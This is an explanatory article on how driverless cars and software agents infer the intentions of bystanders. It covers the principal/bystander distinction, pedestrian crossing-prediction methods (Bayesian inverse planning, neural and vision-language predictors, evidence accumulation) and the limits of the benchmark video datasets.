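# How AI Systems Infer the Intentions of Bystanders: Evidence from Driverless Cars and Software Agents

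## Who is a bystander, and why must an AI system infer what one wants?

An AI system acts on someone's behalf, but its actions also affect people who have never given it an instruction. For example, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger may detect a woman standing at the kerb. She might be about to cross, or she might be waiting for a friend or finishing a text message. The passenger chose a destination in the app, but the woman has told the car nothing, so it must infer what she wants. It has perhaps two seconds in which to slow down or carry on.

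Encounters of this sort are now routine in several American cities. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put their weekly total at over four million miles and 400,000 rides. The fleet had reached 4,488 by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A car on a city street passes far more people than it carries, and engineers and psychologists have spent years studying how it should infer what those people intend. Software agents, the programs that send emails, buy things and edit files for a user, raise a similar problem that has been studied much less.

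### Principals and bystanders

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows and on whose behalf it acts. A *bystander* is any other person whom the system's actions can affect. In the taxi, the passenger and the company that runs the car are both principals. The company's rules limit what the passenger can ask for, so the passenger can change the destination but cannot order the car through a red light. The woman at the kerb is a bystander.

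The AI company Anthropic drew much the same line in January 2026 in *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which describes how its Claude models should behave. It uses "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and for whom it should act. It distinguishes them from "those whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties in a conversation. Principals' interests count as well, so the two groups differ in whether Claude should give weight to their instructions. If the woman shouts "Stop!", the car should probably brake because her shout is excellent evidence that something is wrong in the street. The passenger's choice of destination, by contrast, settles where the car goes even if it isn't evidence of anything.

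Whether someone is a principal depends on their role, which can change. A passenger becomes a bystander once they get out and walk round the front of the car.

The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person acts for another. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares that law with the way computer scientists think about agents. In law, a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent takes on a duty of loyalty. The law also protects the third party with whom the agent deals. A seller, for example, may need to know that the agent is acting for a principal before deciding whether to do business. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has mostly modelled the agent and its user and left out the third party.

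That complaint fits shopping agents, which are their subject, better than it fits driverless cars. The legal third party is also narrower than the bystander, since a seller chooses to deal with a buyer's agent, while a person at the kerb has not chosen to deal with a taxi. Still, "third party" is the usual term for software agents, and it can be as broad as "bystander".

Most experiments in human-robot interaction had taken place in laboratories, with people who had come in to use a robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) considered everyone else in *The Forgotten in HRI*. The call for papers for their workshop, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) sent out as *Deadline extended*, contrasts users, who deliberately seek an interaction with a robot, with "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, who happen to be where the robot is. The organisers used delivery robots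 on city pavements as their example and invited work on behaviour such as negotiating the right of way with a robot, bullying it or trying to steal it.

The term caught on at least a little. The fieldwork for *Incidental encounters with robots* (2022) covered more than three hundred such meetings in a public outdoor space. It relied partly on breaching experiments, in which a researcher breaks an unspoken social rule to see how people respond. "Incidentally copresent" describes the woman at the kerb well, but it leaves out anyone whom a system affects from a distance.

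### Three kinds of non-principal

People who are not principals differ in what they can demand of a system. A pedestrian can demand that a driverless car take care around her, but she has no authority to give it instructions, such as a new route.

A police officer or crossing guard directing traffic by hand has authority over a driverless car but is not its principal, because the car is still working for its passenger while it waits to be waved on. The law determines that authority, but before the car can obey, it must infer whether the person is really an official, whether the gesture is meant for it or for the car behind it, and whether the gesture still applies once a bus has pulled in front of the officer.

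Waymo faced a version of that last problem in 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly obstructed the officer and there was a collision. The company finished updating its software on November 6 and filed a recall later that month. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* raises the reverse worry, that someone with no authority could stand in the road and wave a car through a red light.

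A bystander may also be absent when the system acts. Suppose a user tells a software agent to move Thursday's meeting, and the agent emails a colleague to say that it is now on Friday. The colleague may be unable to meet on Friday. The agent cannot see his posture or gaze, and he doesn't know the agent exists until its message arrives. Riedl and Desai repeat a hypothetical from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which someone asks an agent how to get out of a boring class and the agent phones in a bomb threat. Everyone else in the building is then a third party who took no part in the conversation.

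Non-principals can also be sorted by what they are. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists other humans, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents and search results. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other speaker is a non-principal human. How AI developers require their systems to treat such people is separate from what a system has to find out about them. Authority and presence matter most for finding out. The other speaker is present and can answer a question, and the colleague with the meeting could answer one too if the agent wrote to him before changing anything.

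### Goal, intention and action

"What does she want?" can mean several things. The woman's *goal* is the outcome she wants, such as being in the bakery across the road. Her *intention* is what she has decided or is disposed to do, such as cross here, ahead of the taxi. Her *action* is what she then does, and it is the only one of the three that a camera can record.

People's goals, intentions and actions often don't match. Two people can share the goal of reaching the bakery while one means to cross here and the other means to walk down to the lights. Someone who intends to cross may notice the taxi's speed and hang back, so the video shows a person standing still. A man who steps off the kerb may only be trying to see round a parked van. Footage of what people did is therefore an imperfect guide to what they intended, and a forecast can be right about someone's action but wrong about their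 intention, or the reverse.

The taxi mostly needs to infer the pedestrian's intention, which exists before her first step and so gives the earliest warning. The bakery matters mainly as a reason to think she might cross at all. The agent emailing a colleague instead needs to infer whether Friday would suit him, and has no use for a forecast of his next movement.

### Why the system has to infer

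Instructions from principals need interpreting too. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several to choose from. Riedl and Desai describe an agent whose principal wants a document sent by overnight mail but has not named a carrier. The law gives such an agent *implied authority* to do whatever it can reasonably understand the task to require. In both cases, though, the agent has an instruction to start from and is uncertain about its details. If the uncertainty is serious, the agent can ask, which is what Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to do when a request is truly ambiguous.

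Someone standing at the kerb gives a driverless car no instruction to interpret, and the car usually has no chance to ask what they want. Human drivers can ask, in a sense. Hogan points out that people wave each other ahead at stop signs and look at faces to judge attention, and calls driving "a social behavior" for that reason. A driverless car can still observe a wave or a glance, but it cannot ask with a facial expression of its own.

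An AI system may also have very little time to infer what a bystander wants. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she got out of a car in a line of stopped vehicles and crossed quickly through the gap in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still struck her; she fell, then walked to the kerb. At that speed a car covers ten metres in 1.3 seconds, and its sensors can detect little of a child behind a large vehicle until she is already in the road.

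A car that stopped for everyone near a kerb, as if they were all about to cross, would hardly move on a shopping street. Its passenger would not arrive, and the drivers behind would be stuck following a car that brakes for people reading their phones. Ignoring everyone until they step out is plainly worse. Any speed between those extremes amounts to a guess about what the people on the pavement will do, even if no engineer has written the guess down.

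### Perceive, predict, plan, act

In computer science, an agent is, at its simplest, a loop. Riedl and Desai describe it as a function from percepts (what the system senses) to effectors (the parts it acts with). The actions may change the surroundings, which produces new percepts. Engineers usually divide a driverless car's loop into four steps, which the car repeats many times a second.

1. *Perceive.* Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw readings. Software turns these into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity: one adult pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, half a metre from the kerb, stationary. It also tracks each object from moment to moment, so that the woman now is the same woman as a tenth of a second ago.
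2. *Predict.* For each person and vehicle on the list, the software works out several possible futures and how likely each one is. The woman may stay put, or she may step out and cross at walking pace.
3. *Plan.* The *planner* is the part that chooses the car's next movements. It compares candidate paths and speeds against the predicted futures, weighing the chance of a collision against the traffic rules, the passenger's comfort and progress towards the destination.
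4. *Act.* The car converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. A moment later it senses the street again, including anything the woman has done in response.

Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of these jobs at once, which makes it harder to tell where one job ends and another begins. The system still has to do each job, and the jobs still depend on each other. If the perception software mistakes the woman for a signpost, the system may reasonably predict that she will stay put and be wrong.

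The likelihoods in the prediction step are *degrees of belief*. A probability of 0.2 that the woman will cross expresses how strongly the evidence so far supports her crossing, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), even though she will either cross or not. New evidence should change the number, so if she pockets her phone and looks up the road, 0.2 might become 0.6. The system's *belief* about her is the whole set of such probabilities, one for each thing she might intend.

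### Remote assistance

When a driverless vehicle's software cannot work out what is happening, it can call a person for *remote assistance*, which is information or advice from a distant human who does not drive the vehicle. The truck company Aurora helped write an industry guideline on remote assistance, published in 2023. Under the guideline, the human may advise, but the automated system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

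Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a human agent remotely helps a car that sends a request. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the agent answers it. For example, when the car meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones, the agent confirms which lane they close. In harder cases, the agent proposes a path. One of Waymo's examples is close to the problem of the bystander. A truck needs to get through a blocked, narrow street, but the car does not normally drive on private driveways, so the agent guides it in making room for the truck to pass.

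Nobody watches each car continuously. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. It is hard to judge how much they contribute. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of difficult situations unaided, but seven companies all declined to say how often their remote staff step in when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked them for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report comes from a critic, but it relies largely on the companies' own letters. Tesla's staff fit the definition only loosely because, according to its reply, they can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

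The companies also assured the senator that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. The report contrasts this assurance with an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

In any case, a remote agent would answer too late to help the woman at the kerb. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 17 mph, a car travels more than two metres in the time it takes to send a question and receive an answer over even the faster link, and the agent also needs time to look at the picture.

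## How does a machine infer what a pedestrian is about to do?

A driverless car has to predict what a pedestrian will do from what its sensors record, often over less than a second. Researchers usually reduce the problem to *crossing prediction*, which means forecasting whether the pedestrian will be in the road within a set time, typically one or two seconds. One method is to start with a model of how people choose their actions and infer which intention best explains the pedestrian's behaviour. Another, which uses much the same cues, is to train a neural network on footage of people who crossed and people who didn't.

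### The cues

| Cue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A person at the kerb or beside a marked crossing is likelier to step out than one by a shop window | People also stand at the kerb to wait for buses and taxis |
| Speed and direction | Walking towards the road points to crossing, and walking along it points the other way | Someone who plans to cross may stroll along the pavement until the traffic clears |
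| Posture | A forward lean or a lifted foot often comes just before a step | A heavy bag or a limp changes posture too |
| Head direction | A look at the traffic suggests that the person is checking whether it is safe to go | The person may be looking out for a lift |
| Companions | People who are together tend to cross together | Strangers can stand just as close |
| Traffic lights | A red light for the car makes crossing likelier | Some people cross against the lights |
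| Gap in traffic | The longer the next car will take to arrive, the more attractive it is to go | People differ in the gaps they accept |

These cues do not all appear at once. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) compared crossers with non-crossers in PIE, a collection of dashcam videos from Toronto. Four seconds ahead, 73% of crossers had their heads turned to the road, against 37% of non-crossers. Walking towards the road barely separated the groups at that point (38% against 30%) and became a good cue only in the last two seconds. Standing still was evidence against crossing, since 64% of non-crossers were doing it, but so were 34% of crossers.

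The order makes sense because pedestrians turn their heads before their bodies when they change direction. It also matters because cars take time to stop. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h. A computer reacts faster, but the brakes take just as long, so a car that waits for the pedestrian to move before braking may not stop in time.

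Unlike the other cues in the table, the gap in traffic describes the woman's opportunity to cross, not her behaviour. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of how people make decisions in traffic. Models of crossing commonly measure the gap as *time-to-arrival*, the time the approaching car will take to reach the pedestrian. A car 25 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds at 17 mph but in 1.9 seconds at 30 mph, so the woman might cross in the first case and wait in the second.

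Cues can also conflict. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian's decision as a trade-off between "yielding to vehicles" and "following the crowd". If the woman's friend walks out, she may follow him into a gap she would have refused alone.

### Inverse planning

Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal. If the woman wants to reach the bakery, it is sensible for her to walk to the kerb, wait for a gap and cross. *Inverse planning* means inferring a goal from observed actions, by assuming that people act roughly rationally towards their goals and working out which goal would make those actions sensible.

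Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason like this about each other. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot move through a maze with a wall and three possible goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a solid wall, they rated A and B about equally, because that route was the shortest way to both. When the dot made the same early movements but the wall had a gap offering a shortcut to B, they thought B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

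What a pedestrian doesn't do can therefore be evidence of what they intend. If a woman walks straight past a zebra crossing, a car has some reason to predict that she will stay on her side of the road, even though she would move the same way if there were no crossing.

In the mazes, the researchers set the penalty for each move themselves. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, had a program learn the penalties from paths people had walked, so that robots could reach their destinations without getting in people's way. The program learns which features of a place people avoid or prefer, so it can make predictions after the layout changes or in a different place. Rehder and Kloeden (2015), in *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, applied a similar idea to road safety by treating the pedestrian's destination as a hidden variable, which the system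 has to infer because no sensor can measure it.

### Working out a belief

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which in this setting reads:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the person has done anything informative. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of those actions if the person had that goal. Multiplying the two for every goal, then scaling the results to add up to one, gives the updated belief. The rule works equally well with intentions in place of goals, which suits the car better.

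Suppose 30% of people who stand where the woman is standing mean to cross, so the prior is 0.3. She takes a step towards the kerb. People who mean to cross do this with probability 0.8, and people who don't mean to cross do it with probability 0.2.

- For crossing, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- For not crossing, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The belief that she means to cross is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

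Then she glances at the car. The probability of a glance is 0.6 if she means to cross and 0.4 if she does not. The two products become 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 and 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056, so the probability that she means to cross rises to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.056) = 0.72.

The glance raises the belief less than the step does because a crosser is only one and a half times as likely as a non-crosser to glance, but four times as likely to step. Vinkestijn and You's percentages can be used in the same calculation. Starting again from 0.3, a head turned to the road four seconds ahead would raise the belief to 0.46, and walking towards the road would raise it only to 0.35.

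The calculation treats the two cues as independent given her intention, which means that among pedestrians with the same intention, those who step up to the kerb are no more or less likely to glance at the traffic than those who don't. This is often false. If everyone who steps up to a kerb glances at the traffic, whatever they intend, then the glance adds no information and the probability that she means to cross should stay at 0.63. A system that multiplies overlapping cues as if they were independent becomes too confident.

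To predict whether a pedestrian will cross, the system must also account for how often people act on their intentions. Suppose it estimates a 72% chance that a pedestrian means to cross. If 90% of people who mean to cross are in the road within two seconds, and 2% of people who don't mean to cross end up there anyway, the chance that this pedestrian will be in the road within two seconds is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.02, or about 0.65. This is lower than 0.72 because some people who intend to cross hang back.

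### How rational is the pedestrian?

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. Engineers can count them in footage, or derive them from the assumption of rough rationality. The usual formula for doing so is the *noisy-rational* choice model:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" measures how well the action serves the goal, minus drawbacks such as time and effort. The function exp raises e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets, so better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

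Let a step towards the kerb be worth one unit more than standing still if the woman means to cross, and one unit less if she does not. The formula then gives:

| β | Chance of a step if she means to cross | Chance of a step if she does not | Belief after a step, from a prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

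The assumed β in the worked example is thus about 1.39. Its meaning depends on the units used to measure value, so a β from a maze can't be applied to a street.

A high β makes a system learn quickly from each action, which is dangerous when the person is less orderly than it assumes. Suppose the woman stands still instead of stepping. With β at 3 the belief that she means to cross collapses from 0.3 to 0.02, and with β at 0.5 it slips only to 0.21. If she has merely paused to put her phone away, the first car has all but ruled out a crossing that is about to happen. (A system can also lower β when a person keeps confounding its forecasts.)

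Lowering β does not account for every kind of irrationality, however. The formula allows for random slips but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, not for other ways in which people are only approximately rational. A low β describes a drunk man's weaving tolerably well, because the weaving is noisy. But if he always thinks the car is further away than it is, he may walk straight and purposefully into a gap that is too small, because of a false belief rather than a random slip. Baker and colleagues' maze models could not represent such a mistake, because they assumed that the dot could see the whole maze.

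Children cause a different difficulty. A child may be chasing a ball, a goal missing from the system's list, and she may run without looking. In the worked example, when a pedestrian steps towards the kerb but does *not* glance at the car, the belief that he means to cross falls from 0.63 to 0.53, since most people who mean to cross look first. That is correct for adults who behave like those the numbers are based on, but for the child it lowers the car's expectation just when she most needs it to brake. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera-based road safety, lists differences in how children, adults and older people move and react as a problem for sensing. A system that can recognise a child could use separate likelihoods for her, if these have been measured.

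People also change their minds. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. A model with one fixed goal can only treat this as noise, so they built a second model in which goals can change along the way, and a third that allows for errands, such as posting a letter first. The model with changing goals best matched the judgements volunteers made as the movement unfolded. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled people who plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their program could infer goals even from attempts that failed or had to double back. That would help a car interpret a pedestrian who starts to cross to the bakery, sees a van and steps back, but still wants to get there.

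### Predictors that learn from video

Most recent crossing predictors contain no explicit theory of goals. Engineers give a neural network many short clips, each labeled with whether the pedestrian crossed, and adjust the network until its answers match the labels. Li and Müller (2025) describe a typical model from the Technical University of Berlin in *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network*. The model uses 16 video frames, about half a second, to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

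1. Existing programs prepare the inputs. For every frame, one program finds 18 joints on the pedestrian's body, another labels the parts of the scene (road, vehicle and so on), and a third estimates how far away everything is. The system adds the car's speed, a rectangle marking where the pedestrian is, a close-up picture of the pedestrian and a matching close-up of the distances. That makes seven inputs.
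2. The joints, the rectangle and the speed form a motion stream. Each joint has two coordinates, the rectangle takes four numbers and the speed takes one, so a frame becomes a list of 41 numbers. A *transformer*, a network that weighs each part of its input against all the other parts, converts the 16 lists into a description of how the pedestrian and the car are moving.
3. The pictures and maps go through another transformer, which has already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The estimated distances help to pick out the regions that deserve the most weight. The result is a local stream about the pedestrian and a global stream about the street.
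4. The network fuses the three streams. For each frame it gives every stream a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the weights were 0.5 for motion, 0.3 for the pedestrian's appearance and 0.2 for the street, the fused description would be half motion. The weights can change from one frame to the next.
5. A further transformer compares the 16 fused frames. Li and Müller found that it gave more weight to frames 12 to 16, the ones closest to the moment of prediction.
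6. A small final network turns the result into a probability that the pedestrian will cross.

During training, each prediction gets a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the woman crosses and the network gave crossing a probability of 0.72, the penalty is 0.33. If it gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The training program slightly changes millions of the network's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty, then repeats this with more clips.

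Li and Müller also found that removing the pictures and maps from the system reduced accuracy more than removing the motion stream, though both losses were noticeable. Posture and speed alone are weak evidence of whether there is a crossing in front of the pedestrian.

The network picks up something like a prior from its training clips, without anyone choosing it. In one subset of JAAD, the dashcam collection that Li and Müller used, 495 of 686 pedestrians (72%) cross. Most people on a shopping street are not about to step in front of a particular car, so a network trained only on that subset would probably predict too many crossings. The labels record actions, not intentions, so any skill the network has at reading intentions is a by-product of learning to predict actions.

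The main assumption behind training is that the pedestrians a car meets will resemble those in the clips. If the clips contain few children, the network has little to learn from about how children move. A drunk adult's stagger may resemble nothing in its training, but the final step will still produce a number between 0 and 1, and that number can be close enough to either end to suggest a confident prediction. An engineer can at least read the assumptions of an inverse-planning model and ask whether they fit a six-year-old, whereas a trained network's assumptions are much harder to inspect because they are spread across its internal numbers.

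Some designs add an intermediate step. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) first predicts the pedestrian's path and the car's speed over the next two seconds, then uses both predictions to judge whether the pedestrian will cross. This helps if the predicted path is good, but when the pedestrian is standing still, there may be little movement to extrapolate from.

Wu and colleagues predict jointly whether each person in the scene will cross. Their system assigns a score, called energy, to each combination of who crosses and who doesn't, and looks for the combination with the lowest energy. One part of the energy is the same logarithmic penalty as before, calculated for each person separately. Another part depends on pairs of people, and a third on how each person relates to the surroundings.

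Suppose the individual evidence gives the woman a 0.45 chance of crossing and her friend a 0.9 chance. If the system judged them separately, it would predict that he crosses and she stays, because that combination has a penalty of 0.70, compared with 0.90 for both crossing. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for splitting up two people who seem to be together raises the first combination to 1.20, so the system predicts that both will cross. The system treats people as possibly together if they stand close and face the same way, so it could also link the friend to a stranger waiting for a bus beside him.

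Many of these systems use a fixed threshold to turn the probability into a yes-or-no answer. The system in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts "crossing" at 0.5 or above, and takes about 17 milliseconds per clip. A yes-or-no answer is convenient for scoring, but the probability itself is more useful for planning, because 0.51 and 0.99 may call for different braking.

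All of these are university systems, and their designs are not evidence of what a commercial robotaxi runs. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a robotaxi's view of the street because it uses footage that Waymo released for research, taken from three cameras on its cars. The extra cameras matter at junctions, where people approach from the side. But the researchers built their own predictor, so their results don't show how Waymo's software uses that footage to infer what pedestrians will do.

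### Asking a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It has learned from a wide range of general material, so it may recognise a school gate or a person hailing a taxi without having seen many in dashcam clips. Some researchers use such models without further training. For example, *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) describes a system that passes raw video and a structured question to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

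The prompt can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4V whether the pedestrian in a red box intended to cross, and it was right 54% of the time. Telling it to look at posture, limbs and body orientation raised its accuracy to 62%. Adding the car's speed as a number gave 64%, and describing how the speed had changed over a stated interval gave 72%. Prompts with words for things a camera can see, such as "posture" and "movement", did better than prompts with words such as "desire" and "tendency".

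Vinkestijn and You go further and retrain part of the model for the task. Their system tiles eight frames into one image, with a red box around the pedestrian, and adds a sentence about the car's recent speed. In the prompt, they explain that a pedestrian two to four seconds away from crossing shows it more in planning than in movement. They list seven cues to check, including the pedestrian's head, the traffic light and other people, then ask for a one-word answer, yes or no.

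A language model chooses each word from a set of probabilities, so the researchers calculate a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of using only the word chosen. They divide the probability of "yes" by the total for both words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.75. They then combine this score with the output of a conventional predictor, which uses position and speed, in an average with adjustable weights. The combination did better than either part alone on the Toronto videos.

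The model relied heavily on the car's own speed, which should worry anyone who wants to put such a model in a driverless car. The researchers retrained it with different cues in the prompt and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards identifying pedestrians who cross and penalises false alarms. When predicting four seconds ahead, the model scored 0.55 with all the cues, 0.56 with only the car's speed, and 0.38 with every cue except speed.

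Although the car's speed isn't part of the pedestrian's behavior, it may predict crossing partly because people cross when a car slows for them. But a human was driving the car that filmed the Toronto videos, and probably braked in many clips after seeing the pedestrian or the red light. To that extent, the model's prediction relies on the driver's forecast, which a driverless car doesn't have. If a driverless car keeps its speed because it has detected nothing amiss, its steady speed becomes evidence that nobody is about to cross.

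The approach also assumes that the camera image preserves the cues. Vinkestijn and You had to shrink each frame to 336 by 336 pixels to fit the model on one processor, which left a distant pedestrian only a few pixels tall. At that size the turn of a head may disappear, especially if the pedestrian is a child. The score, which is the relative probability of two words, also has to be checked against what pedestrians did, because people may not cross three times out of four when it is 0.75.

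### Evidence that builds up over time

A predictor with a fixed window starts afresh with each half-second of video. *Evidence accumulation* models instead treat a decision as a total that grows or shrinks until it is large enough to act on. Psychologists developed them to explain human choices and reaction times. Bontje and colleagues found 28 publications since 2014 that apply them to people in traffic, and most use some version of the *drift-diffusion* model:

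dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence so far, and dD is the change in it over a very short time dt. The *drift*, v, is the average rate at which evidence arrives. The last term adds random fluctuation, with σ setting its size. D starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for crossing and one for waiting, and the pedestrian decides when it reaches either one. In traffic, the drift usually changes from moment to moment. As a car's time-to-arrival shrinks, the drift can turn from crossing towards waiting. A cautious person has boundaries further apart, and someone in a hurry may start closer to the crossing boundary.

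Here the model describes how the woman decides. Several comparisons that Bontje and colleagues review suggest that accumulation explains the timing of people's responses better than a fixed delay does. But accumulation models do not consistently outperform other kinds, and most studies did not test them on data other than those used to fit them.

A car can use the same idea to predict what the pedestrian will do. *Context-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction with Evidence Accumulation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Azarmi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, adds a mechanism inspired by drift-diffusion to a predictor that combines the pedestrian's appearance and movement with the wider scene. The system's confidence grows as evidence comes in, and Azarmi reports that this produced earlier and steadier inferences. Steadiness helps the car's planner because a predicted probability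 that jumps between 0.3 and 0.8 from one frame to the next would make the car repeatedly brake and release.

Bayes' rule is itself a form of accumulation. If belief is expressed as the natural logarithm of the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing, each cue adds to a running total that starts at the prior. A prior of 0.3 becomes −0.85. The step towards the kerb adds 1.39 and the glance adds 0.41, for a total of about 0.94, which converts back to a probability of 0.72. If the car should act only at a belief of 0.9, the boundary is 2.2, and the total for the woman is still below it.

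Accumulation can also go wrong. A head that stays turned for half a second appears in 16 frames, but it is still only one look. If a system counted every frame as a new glance and added 0.41 each time, its belief would rise from 0.3 to above 0.99 from that one look. Old evidence can also remain in the total for too long. If a man walks briskly to the kerb and then stops to answer his phone, he has changed his mind, but the total still includes his walk. Some accumulation models therefore "leak", which means that older evidence gradually counts for less. If the leak is too fast, the system loses what it gained by watching for longer.

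Accumulating evidence requires time above all, and the system may have none. When stopped vehicles hide a child, as in Santa Monica, the cameras cannot record a turn of the head four seconds beforehand or an approach to the kerb. The system can, however, adjust its starting estimate in advance. Near a school, beside a row of stopped cars, it can begin with a higher probability that someone it has not yet detected will step out.

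## How accurate are these inferences, and for whom?

The best models for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross are right more than 90% of the time on some tests. How meaningful that figure is depends heavily on the test, and most published scores come from only three dashcam video datasets (JAAD, PIE and PSI).

### The videos

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) presents 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds each, cut from about 240 hours of driving. About four-fifths come from Kremenchuk, Ukraine, and most of the rest from North York in Toronto. Only a few were filmed at night, sunrise or sunset. The labels record each pedestrian's visible actions, such as looking at the traffic, slowing down or crossing.

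JAAD comes in two versions. The smaller, JAAD-beh, has 686 pedestrians, 72% of whom cross. The larger, JAAD-all, adds 2,100 people who were in view but did not cross, according to *ACIT* (2025), which describes another crossing predictor. Including them lowers the share of crossers to 18%.

For the *PIE* dataset, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) filmed more than six hours of daytime driving in downtown Toronto, in sunny or overcast weather. They labelled 1,842 pedestrians who were close enough to the road to interact with the car, and 512 of them (28%) crossed in front of it. A sensor recorded the car's speed, whereas the JAAD dataset describes speed only in words such as "moving slow".

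In the usual test on both collections, a system uses half a second of video to forecast one to two seconds ahead. For people who don't cross, that interval ends at the last frame in which they are visible, as Li, Zhong and Müller (2025) explain in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*. Someone who lets the car pass and then crosses behind it can therefore count as a non-crosser.

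*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses data closer to ordinary driving. For a year, cameras in 110 drivers' own cars recorded more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians. In over 3,000 of these, the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction, and *PSI* uses a random sample of 196 of those. Its test is also different, because the model must infer from half a second of video what the pedestrian intends in the next frame. The score therefore measures how well the model identifies a present intention rather than how well it forecasts a crossing.

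### Labels of intention and labels of action

Footage shows whether a pedestrian crossed, but to know for certain what they intended, researchers would have to stop them in the street and ask. Rasouli and colleagues instead asked other people to judge. Five volunteers in a laboratory watched a short clip of every pedestrian in PIE, and more than 700 people online, all living in Canada or the United States, gave ten more answers per clip. Participants were asked "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" and chose one of five answers, from a definite no to a definite yes.

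The two groups' average answers were similar (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The hardest cases were people at the kerb who were busy with a phone or a companion, and people who might have been waiting for a bus.

By these judgements, 512 pedestrians wanted to cross and did, 898 wanted to cross but did not, and 430 did not want to cross. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different totals. On either count, nearly two-thirds of the people who seemed to want to cross did not cross in front of the car. Many of them were presumably waiting for it to pass.

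This makes a large difference to scores. Suppose a model reproduced the raters' judgements perfectly, but researchers scored it on whether people crossed. It would be right about the 512 and the 430 but wrong about the 898, an accuracy of 51%, even though it made no mistakes about intention.

A high accuracy score can also overstate how well a model infers intentions. Rasouli and colleagues' model matched their raters' judgments 79% of the time. But the raters thought that about 77% of the pedestrians in the whole collection wanted to cross, so a program that always answered "yes" would do almost as well if the test clips had the same mix.

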